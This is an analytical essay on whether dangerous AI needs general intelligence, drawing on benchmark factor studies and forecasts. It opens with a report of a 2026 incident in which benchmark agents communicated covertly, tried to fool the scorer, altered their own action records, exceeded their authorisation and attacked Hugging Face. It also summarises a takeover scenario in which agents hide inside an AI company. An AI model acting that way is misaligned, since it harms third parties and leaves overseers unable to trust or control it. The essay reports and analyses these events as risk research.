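An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 showed how far a large group of real systems would get. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found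 a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than get the answers. They had already found a way to work out the hidden strings, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got the string by the wrong method. The investigators used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits, on 11 July. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or the records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 spoke of helping or empowering the other agents. The investigators did not have time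 to check these classifications in detail.

Those 66 come closest to what instrumental convergence predicts. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful, as one would expect from a planner seeking power that might serve many purposes. Unlike the textbook power-seeker, however, some gave up their own chance of passing, and ended their own runs, to get information for the group. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

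They also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another continued but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third thought of emailing the owner of a private dataset, worried that this would be manipulative and asked the other agents for their consent, and the plan went no further. These are examples of what Carlsmith calls inhibitions. But of the 533 agents that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

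This weakens an argument Thorstad made a month earlier. GPT-4o's answer about the tumours showed that a model could recognise and state a moral reason. OpenAI's agents could do the same, and most of them went ahead anyway. His main claim still holds, because the agents were trying to get a better test score, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they were trying to rule anyone.

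OpenAI described a less dramatic problem the same month. One of its models tended to take unwanted actions without permission while pursuing the user's goal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* (2026), sees such behaviour as an early form of instrumental convergence. But OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept the model aligned for longer. The model may therefore have taken some of these actions because it forgot a limit, which doesn't require any understanding of power.

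### How far the agents got

The agents at Hugging Face clearly noticed that unauthorised options would help them. They also gained considerable local power, including access to private databases and to computing resources belonging to another company's customer. There is much less evidence that they could keep that power. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of them, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators think that something outside the agents' control ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. One of these agents wrongly guessed that the service was overwhelmed and decided to wait until it recovered.

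The agents kept their access for so long partly because people were slow to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June. But even after OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, agents in a new experiment had set up others by the evening of 8 July. OpenAI has also reported that agents got further into its own systems after 13 July, a period the investigators did not study. A group of agents may not need to hold power continuously if each new batch can notice the same opportunity and take it again.

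The agents' understanding was very uneven. They feared a scorer that would check how they had got the string, but OpenAI was not checking this, so they could have passed by submitting it. Some of them altered the records of their own actions, but wherever the investigators saw the reasoning behind this, the aim was to fool the scorer and never the humans who might read the same records. They put great effort into fooling a check that nobody was running and gave much less thought to the people who could stop them. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) argues that awareness has several dimensions, and that a system may be sophisticated in one and have minimal capacity in others. The agents fit this description, since they knew a lot about software but acted as if they knew little about institutions.

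Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, takes a more alarming view. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. In late August she expected that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such agents could recruit later, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company handed over more and more of its work. By the time the agents controlled the company, governments and armed forces might depend on its AI.

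On this route the agents would not need their own power stations or chip factories for a long time, because, as a reader commented on Cotra's post, humans would go on supplying the computing power and developing better models. The agents would have to stay hidden to keep their position. That takes a good understanding of the people who might find them, and July's agents showed little sign of having it. They would also be relying on their successors to become capable enough to do the rest. Cotra's estimate is best read as a measure of how far the agents' motives and cooperation had come. Nothing they did in July shows whether they could keep power without people, since they all ran on computers that people owned, powered and could switch off.

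The incident can't show that a narrow system could do the same, because these were general-purpose models. They included an internal OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators also used to read and sort the agents' records. Despite their broad knowledge, many of the agents misjudged how they would be scored, and at least one failed to recognise that people had shut it out. Broad knowledge may be necessary to hold power against an organised response, but it was not sufficient in July.

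## Whether dangerous abilities come apart in real AI systems

A machine could in principle be superhuman at breaking into computers and know almost nothing else, but that doesn't mean anybody will build one. Companies choose training methods based on cost and what customers will pay for, and those methods may produce broad systems even where a narrow one would do. So a defender of Carlsmith's criteria could be right that danger doesn't require general intelligence, even if nobody ever builds a dangerous narrow machine. A critic can't show that breadth is necessary just by pointing out that the most capable systems today are all broad, because that is a fact about how developers train AI in 2026.

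### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both tests rank the models identically. The figure is 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

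The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in people in 1904 and proposed that a single factor, *g* or general intelligence, lay behind it. Researchers now use the methods that grew out of his work on AI, with models taking the place of people. One of these, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If there are K tests, each rescaled to have a variance of 1, this sum accounts for a share of the total variation equal to

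share = λ₁ / K,

where λ₁ is the variance of the weighted sum. With 12 unrelated tests and a great many models, the share would be about a twelfth. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the method to 96 model configurations (a model at two reasoning settings counts as two) and found a λ₁ of 9.53, which makes the share 79.4%. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside whatever is peculiar to a single test and looks only at what the tests have in common.

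Earlier studies found similar results. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor across 12 tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. One component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and three captured about 97%. Within each family of models, the main component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only weaker models and their scores on simpler tests. This may be their most useful result for Carlsmith's critic, because acting as an agent is closer to planning than answering exam questions is.

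More recent studies all find this pattern but differ on how strong it is. They include Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 65.6% |
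| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | Principal components | About half |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | Principal components | 79.4% |

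The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the models, tests and methods all differ. The number of factors also depends on the analyst's choices. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, the largest explaining only a third of the shared variation. The "fall" in Krakauer's title is a drop to 64% among only four models released after September 2024. When he added models to the sample one at a time, the share on the same four tests stayed above 90%.

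Epoch AI's Capabilities Index builds on this pattern by combining 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so that a model gets more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. The evidence for a single dimension of capability is that it fits the scores well. Because the index assumes a single dimension, the index itself can't be evidence for it.

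This gives the critic a good practical argument. Among the models that companies have released, those that are better at hacking are usually also better at maths, science and office work. A developer who uses today's methods to build a model with superhuman hacking ability should expect it to have many other abilities too.

### Why a common factor doesn't tie abilities together

We can't conclude from the same numbers that hacking *requires* the other abilities. Rich countries tend to have both more airports and more hospitals, so a factor analysis of countries would find a strong common factor, but a country could close its hospitals and still run its airports. AI scores may rise together for a similar reason. Later models have more computing power and more data of every kind behind them, which would raise all their scores even if the abilities didn't depend on each other.

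Release dates account for some of the pattern. When Krakauer removed the upward trend over time, the share explained by one factor fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is so large that the true change could be zero. Most of the factor remains in both cases. Neither adjustment accounts for differences in how much developers spent on models released in the same month.

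The scores also don't show how even any model's abilities are. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a test of hacking, and 5, 10 and 15 on a test of how governments work. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, and one factor explains all of the variation. Yet the best of the three models is excellent at hacking and very poor at understanding governments. Rescaling the tests removes the difference between their averages, so there can be a strong common factor however uneven a model's abilities are.

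Zhu kept only configurations with scores on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks. This is sensible for his purpose, but it leaves out systems that can do just one thing, such as AlphaGo. If we study only systems that can attempt a wide range of tasks, we won't find out whether one ability can exist without the others. The twelve benchmarks cover abilities such as scientific knowledge, coding, finding information in long texts and following instructions, but they don't test whether a model understands what power would do for it.

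Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. A critic of Carlsmith needs something like the deep world to argue that an AI capable of dangerous hacking must also have broad abilities, because in the contingent world a government could pay to develop hacking ability alone.

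The variation left after the main component gives a little evidence for the contingent world. In Epoch AI's data, models score high on the next component if they are good at agentic tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced maths. A colleague of the analyst recognised Anthropic's Claude models in this pattern, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the extra skill apparently did not carry over to maths. The component is only borderline significant, and the post puts more weight on developers' heavy investment in specialised training data. They would have less reason to invest in it if improving one ability improved them all, though specialised training could also help elsewhere.

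Krakauer also reports trade-offs beneath the common factor. Once he subtracts it, seven of the ten correlations between his five tests become negative, with an average of −0.24. But arithmetic alone would give an average of about −1/4, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. When five tests have nearly equal weights on a factor, what is left after subtracting it has to roughly cancel out. It is more interesting that competition maths still correlates positively with graduate-level science, and simple arithmetic problems with writing code. With 19 models, though, one or two unusual ones could be responsible.

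Zhu's results are harder to dismiss, and they are mixed. He tested whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure anything distinct, and they did not form their own factor under the rule he had set in advance. But he could predict a model's score on one of them slightly better from three factors than from a single average, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. The average alone explained 77% of the variation, so it captures most of the differences between models but misses something real. That is roughly what we would expect if our world matched neither the deep one nor the contingent one exactly.

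A direct test would have to change how a model is trained. For example, a developer could leave out everything about courts and governments and see whether the model was worse at hacking. The studies in the table compare finished models, so they can't show whether it would be.

### Awareness as a by-product

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect breadth, at least in what systems know. In section 3.3 of his 2021 report, he suggests that planning and strategic awareness could appear in a system even if nobody aimed for them. For example, training a system to predict text doesn't seem to require an agent, but a sophisticated enough system might start making plans based on a broad, informed model of the real world because doing so helped it predict.

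The part about knowledge has since proved right for language models, which pick up knowledge from their training text. Filtering that text would be of limited help, because even a collection of only computer code contains payroll systems, court databases and programmers' complaints about their managers, and a hacker needs to understand many of these anyway. The part about planning is less clear, because developers now deliberately train models to act as agents. When a model such as those in the Hugging Face attack makes plans, we can't tell how much of that planning would have appeared without this training.

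If awareness is a by-product, a machine built for one dangerous job may end up with broad knowledge that the job didn't require. This supports the critic's prediction about real systems but weakens the claim that breadth is part of what makes them dangerous. Whether this happens also depends on the training data, since a system that learned only from protein sequences would have no way to learn about off switches.

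Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, writes that a narrow system could probably, in principle, match smart humans across all the scientific work in a field such as physics without the mental machinery to reason about the other hard sciences. In practice, he very strongly expects people to build general reasoners that can do this work before they work out how to build narrow systems that can. He expects the same for open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre.

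His reason is that evolution seems to have produced the general solution first. Our ancestors were under no pressure to do astrophysics or advanced algebra, yet we can do both with the brains we inherited from them. An efficient way of thinking about the physical world apparently applies to many other problems.

The comparison with evolution isn't decisive, because engineers can train a system only on data about a single problem, whereas evolution had no way to produce a brain for astrophysics alone. DeepMind did this with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can and does little else. Bensinger was writing about all the work in a field, and predicting protein shapes is only one part of biology, so AlphaFold doesn't refute him. But a defender of the criteria could reply that a system might need to do only one part of a field's work to be dangerous.

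Bensinger has been right so far about whether general or specialised systems would arrive first. In 2023 he allowed that GPT-4 might already count as AGI on some definitions. The systems that have since reached the top of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, and that companies use for research, are general-purpose language models that succeeded that kind of model. No system specialised in physics or mathematics got there before them. Narrow systems may still come later, once developers know how to cut a general model down to a cheaper specialist. Epoch AI mentions some models made specially for programming, but it describes the field as dominated by models that are at least intended to do everything.

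### A persuader that knew only a board game

The best historical example of an AI system with dangerous-sounding abilities but no others is Cicero, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make and break alliances, and then move at the same time. Meta's researchers reported in 2022 that Cicero played 40 games against people in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

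Cicero had a planner that predicted what every player would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model that wrote messages supporting those moves. If its plan called for France to attack Germany, it could propose this to France, explain what France would gain, and revise the plan based on the reply. Strategy and persuasion are both on Carlsmith's list of skills that bring power. But Cicero's planner represented only the map, the pieces and the other players' likely orders, so it could not plan anything beyond the board.

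Cicero's language model contained some knowledge of the wider world, since Meta's researchers had first trained it on text from the internet, but the planner couldn't use that knowledge. Carlsmith's condition requires a system to plan with the same models that represent power, so Cicero fails it even if its language model had learned about coups.

Cicero shows that planning and persuasion can exist without strategic awareness, but not that persuasion useful for gaining power in the real world can exist without broad knowledge of that world. Cicero could persuade people without understanding much about them because the game limits what players can want, and they all want territory. Persuading a bank clerk to approve a transfer requires knowing something about what clerks worry about and what their managers check. Meta also had records of more than 40,000 human games with conversation to train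 on, and nobody has comparable records of people seizing power.

### Gaps inside a single job

Current models are much broader than Cicero, but they remain uneven even within one profession. OpenAI has measured this on its own staff's work (*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for checking training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

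An outsider would probably call both of these AI engineering and expect anyone good at one to be at least passable at the other. So it is hard to decide what counts as one domain even within a single job.

The figures need some caution because success rates depend on which tasks researchers assign. They may give agents routine monitoring but only the most awkward serving code. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the figures don't isolate changes in ability. The figures also show the agents improving at both shorter and longer tasks, so abilities can evidently improve together while remaining at very different levels. The success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

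Leading models also differ in their strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's general index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra holds the record on the mathematics version, with 170, but Fable leads on the software engineering version, with 167 to Astra's 164. These differences are small, and both models are very good at both subjects. The scores are consistent with companies having some control over where a model is strongest, but they don't support the idea that a leading model could be excellent at one subject and very poor at the other.

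OpenAI's agents are much better evidence of unevenness than the index, but their weakness is in a specialised skill. Neither set of figures shows whether a model can be excellent at hacking and lack an ordinary person's understanding of institutions, which is what the defender and the critic disagree about.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) think the choice between "narrow" and "general" is misleading. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they criticise what they call the linear model, which places all minds on one scale, with narrow AI below humans, AGI level with us, and superintelligence above. On this model, an AI must become about as capable as a person before it can become superintelligent.

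One definition of intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Intelligence becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens, but there are a great many of both and no neutral way to weight them. One formula could give a machine a general intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible formula could give a very different result. Using humans as the standard doesn't solve this problem, because we are also good at only some things. We can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we would achieve very few of our goals at the bottom of the sea.

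They call a mind "familiar" to the extent that it thinks or acts as we do, and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. Building on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", they expect AI to be strange, surpassing us at some things and falling well short at others. They also expect it to sometimes make errors that hardly any human would make, even in the middle of brilliant work. Such a system might never go through a stage where its abilities match a normal person's.

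Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that different abilities are only weakly correlated. The factor analyses raise a difficulty for applying this argument to language models, because their abilities are strongly correlated and one number predicts most of how they differ on the usual tests. But that number only lets us rank language models against each other. It doesn't follow that we can put people, dolphins and AlphaGo on the same scale. The invented hacker with scores of 90 and 15 shows how a set of models could fit one dimension perfectly while all of them were strange by human standards.

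Their view affects both sides of the argument about Carlsmith. A bizarre mistake, such as telling a man to walk to the garage that was going to repair his car, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. So defenders can't show that a system is narrow by listing its mistakes. Outstanding results on one kind of test are also weak evidence of what else a system can do, so we shouldn't infer that a system understands governments just because it is good at breaking into servers.

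They also deny that there is a sharp line between narrow and general intelligence. If they are right, the question of whether the criteria require general intelligence has no yes-or-no answer until someone specifies which goals and environments matter. Specifying them is easier for disempowerment than for intelligence as a whole, because only the domains that bear on power count.

### Broad systems with uneven expertise

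The systems that companies are building now have broad knowledge but perform unevenly across tasks. GPT-6 Astra is typical in being far better at difficult mathematics than at office workflows. Both sides can cite it as evidence. A critic can say that a machine with usable knowledge of nearly every subject is generally intelligent, and that nobody has produced a comparably dangerous one without that knowledge. A defender can say that it is excellent at a few things and unreliable at many others, yet can already break into another company's computers.

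The critic and the defender mean different kinds of breadth. If general intelligence means breadth of knowledge, the critic is right about the systems developers build, because leading models routinely acquire that knowledge and strategic awareness draws on it. If it means expert performance at most jobs, the defender is right, since agents that fail at three-quarters of one ordinary engineering task can still cause serious trouble. If it means breadth of learning ability, it is less clear who is right. Models pick up a new game or piece of software within a single session, but the benchmarks in the factor studies mostly measure what a model can already do.

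A general-purpose model probably doesn't use its knowledge of poetry when it breaks into a server. A defender might still object that it uses only its knowledge of software, and that everything else it knows, such as tax law, is just as irrelevant. This is less plausible for what the model knows about how people choose passwords, what they leave in configuration files and when they look at their logs. An attack that has to survive people's response would draw on more kinds of knowledge. Developers could find out how much of a model's breadth is unnecessary by training without it, but they have little commercial reason to try, because breadth is much of what their customers are paying for.

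## What the answer changes for timelines and probabilities

AI systems will meet a weak condition for danger sooner than a strong one, but a system that only just meets the weak one is less likely to disempower anyone. Carlsmith accepted this when he chose conditions meant to be necessary for danger rather than sufficient, and he warned readers to remember it when assigning probabilities.

The three conditions are not strictly necessary either. In a footnote, Carlsmith accepts that systems that don't meet them might still seek power in unintended ways, which is one reason he treats his final estimate as a lower bound.

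If Carlsmith also required general intelligence, his first premise would become less likely and his fifth, about permanent disempowerment, would become more likely.

### Carlsmith's numbers under a stricter threshold

In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 at 65%. He gave 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to the difficulty of aligning them, 65% to high-impact failures, 40% to disempowerment and 95% to its being a catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he could multiply them:

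0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

The 40% estimate for disempowerment is conditional on a trillion dollars of damage having already occurred. Carlsmith compares that damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humanity losing control altogether, though he thought things would look dire by then.

Now suppose that a stricter threshold, which only general systems meet, lowers the first figure to 0.50 and raises the figure for disempowerment to 0.52. These two numbers are invented, but the result is the same as before:

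0.50 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.52 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

Carlsmith's 65% chance that APS systems become feasible by 2070 can be divided into 50 percentage points for futures where general systems become feasible by then and 15 for futures where only narrower APS systems do. If the middle premises are equally likely in both groups, and disempowerment has a 52% chance in the first, its chance in the second must be zero for the average to be 40%. The stricter threshold therefore excludes only futures that added nothing to the risk.

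If narrower systems could disempower humanity, the total would fall. Let *n* be the chance that they do so in the second group, given the earlier premises. The stricter threshold then excludes a risk of

0.15 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × *n* × 0.95 ≈ 0.03 × *n*.

| Chance of disempowerment with only narrower systems (*n*) | Chance with general systems | Risk still counted | Risk excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
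| 0% | 52% | 5.1% | 0 |
| 10% | 49% | 4.8% | 0.3 points |
| 40% | 40% | 4.0% | 1.2 points |

The risk to humanity is 5.1% in every row, and the definition changes only how much of that risk the argument includes. The table assumes that general systems cause all the disasters in the first group. A narrower system might cause one first, and the stricter threshold would exclude that risk too.

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Shorter timelines alone can't explain this, because raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about something else.

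The same sum shows how the dispute has changed since 2021. If general systems are almost certain to be feasible by 2070, the second group contains hardly any futures, and narrower systems could add to the risk mainly in the years before general ones arrive.

### What the reviewers' estimates show

Open Philanthropy asked the report's reviewers for their own probabilities, and twelve agreed to make their reviews public. The last column of the table gives their overall estimates, which they did not always calculate from the premises.

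| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 95% | 75% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 63% | 64% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 80% | 50% | 12% |
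| David Thorstad | 75% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 95% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | not given separately | not given separately | over 77% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99% | over 80% | well under 1% | under 0.001% |

Wallace and the anonymous computer scientist seem to have read the definition differently. If an APS system has to be very capable, it is unlikely to arrive soon but dangerous when it does, which fits Wallace's 10% and 75%. If almost any competent planner qualifies, such systems are nearly certain to arrive and unlikely to disempower anyone, which fits the computer scientist's figures. The computer scientist was also hesitant about the definition. Wallace suspected that learning to build APS systems would be closely tied to learning to understand an AI's goals, so he may have had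 a quite advanced system in mind.

Other reviewers don't fit this pattern. Kokotajlo gave the two premises 77% and 95%. He expected APS systems early, with a median date of 2030, and was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond. The anonymous engineer gave both premises 90%. Thorstad gave them 75% and 0.5%, but a lenient reading may not explain the gap, because he also gave only a 0.1% chance that alignment is difficult and doubts that such systems would seek power.

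If different readings explained most of the disagreement, reviewers who gave high probabilities for feasibility should tend to give low ones for disempowerment. Among the eleven who gave both, the rank correlation is close to zero. This test may be slightly unfair, because disempowerment comes after high-impact failures in the argument. A reviewer who expects weak systems to do little damage could give the earlier premise a low probability, as the engineer did with 10%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises gives 9% for the engineer, which fits the pattern much better, but 86% for Kokotajlo, which doesn't fit. The correlation between feasibility and this product is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with eleven people.

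Carlsmith warned that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently, and thought the overall chance of disempowerment was less ambiguous, so the last column is the most informative. As the invented example shows, a different threshold can greatly change the probabilities of two premises without changing their product. But the reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% to over 77%, a factor of more than three million, so they must disagree about much more than what "strategic awareness" means.

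### What current forecasts measure

Nobody seems to publish a regular forecast for APS systems. People who want a date have to use forecasts of something else, and these differ in how much generality they require.

In late October 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. They expected the first "general" system in November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. When Carlsmith wrote his report, the site's forecast for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

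According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the weaker system must handle tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, including the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A single system must have all these skills and be able to explain how it works. None of these requirements tests whether it understands power. When The Decoder published the article, forecasters expected such a system in January 2026. The question was still open after that date, although by the end of the year AI was proving famous conjectures in mathematics. A date for general AI can therefore depend on a video game skill that has no bearing on whether a system could take over a data centre.

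The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones separately. One is the Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

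*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains a simple way to reach such a date. Let the uplift be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

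5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months,

so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028. This sum concerns programming and little else. A company could reach the milestone while its AI remained poor at persuasion or military strategy.

The project's timelines became much shorter in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. A company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This is general intelligence in the sense of expert performance, and the project has called it "AGI".

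The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. METR was significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

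| Milestone | What it requires | Recent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Replacing a company's software engineers | Mid-2028 (April median) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replacing its AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | A mixed set of tests, passed by one system | September 2027 |
| General AI | A harder set of tests | November 2030 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beating top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

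The dates do not fall in order of difficulty because different people made the forecasts at different times and on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Someone who expects governments to slow development should expect later dates.

The Superhuman AI Researcher is the milestone closest to Carlsmith's capability condition, since he counts scientific research and engineering among the tasks that bring power. It would be an APS system if it also planned and was strategically aware. A defender of his criteria should therefore give more weight to this forecast than to the ones for general AI. A critic who thinks that danger requires expert performance in every field should look at Top-Expert-Dominating AI instead. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the two could arrive within months of each other, because automated researchers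 would speed up the work that leads to general systems. The dispute would then make little difference to dates, but it would matter more if AI mastered AI research years before it mastered everything else.

### How past forecasts have done

These dates may be too early or too late. Lifland's median for general AI moved from 2031 to 2035 during 2025, then moved sharply earlier. But most forecasters have underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

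The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, over a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although he had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

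Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate than those about mathematics and coding. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. This fits the view that AI's abilities are uneven, although revenue at AI companies grew faster than superforecasters expected. If a few outstanding skills are enough to make a system dangerous, the mistakes about mathematics and coding give reason to worry that it will come sooner than forecasts suggest. They are a weaker reason for worry if danger requires machines to do most of the work in an economy.

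### Why an AGI date isn't the earliest date of danger

Suppose a government reads that forecasters expect general AI in November 2030 and plans to have its safeguards ready by then. That plan is a mistake even if the forecast is good, because November 2030 is the middle of a distribution, and forecasters think there is a real chance of general AI well before then.

The government has also assumed that only a general system can be dangerous. The date of first danger is whichever comes earlier, the first dangerous general system or the first dangerous narrow one, so it can't be later than the first of these and may be sooner. Suppose the chance of a dangerous general system by the end of 2028 is 30%, and the chance of a dangerous narrow one in the remaining cases is 5%. The total is then

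0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.335, or 33.5%.

A plan that starts from the AGI date leaves out the extra 3.5 points and the possibility that people will use a capable but unambitious AI to seize power themselves.

The claim that disempowerment requires general intelligence doesn't justify the government's plan. The case for that claim is strongest for breadth of knowledge, which leading models already have. AGI forecasts mostly define AGI by something else, such as expert performance or passing a set of tests. A system could therefore be general in the sense the claim requires years before it counted as AGI on Metaculus.

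AGI might also arrive without bringing danger. A system could outperform experts at everything and still not seek power, or its developers might control it well. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 precise enough to test, and argues that it is unlikely to come true. Even if the prediction were right about when such a system will exist, we still wouldn't know what the system would do.

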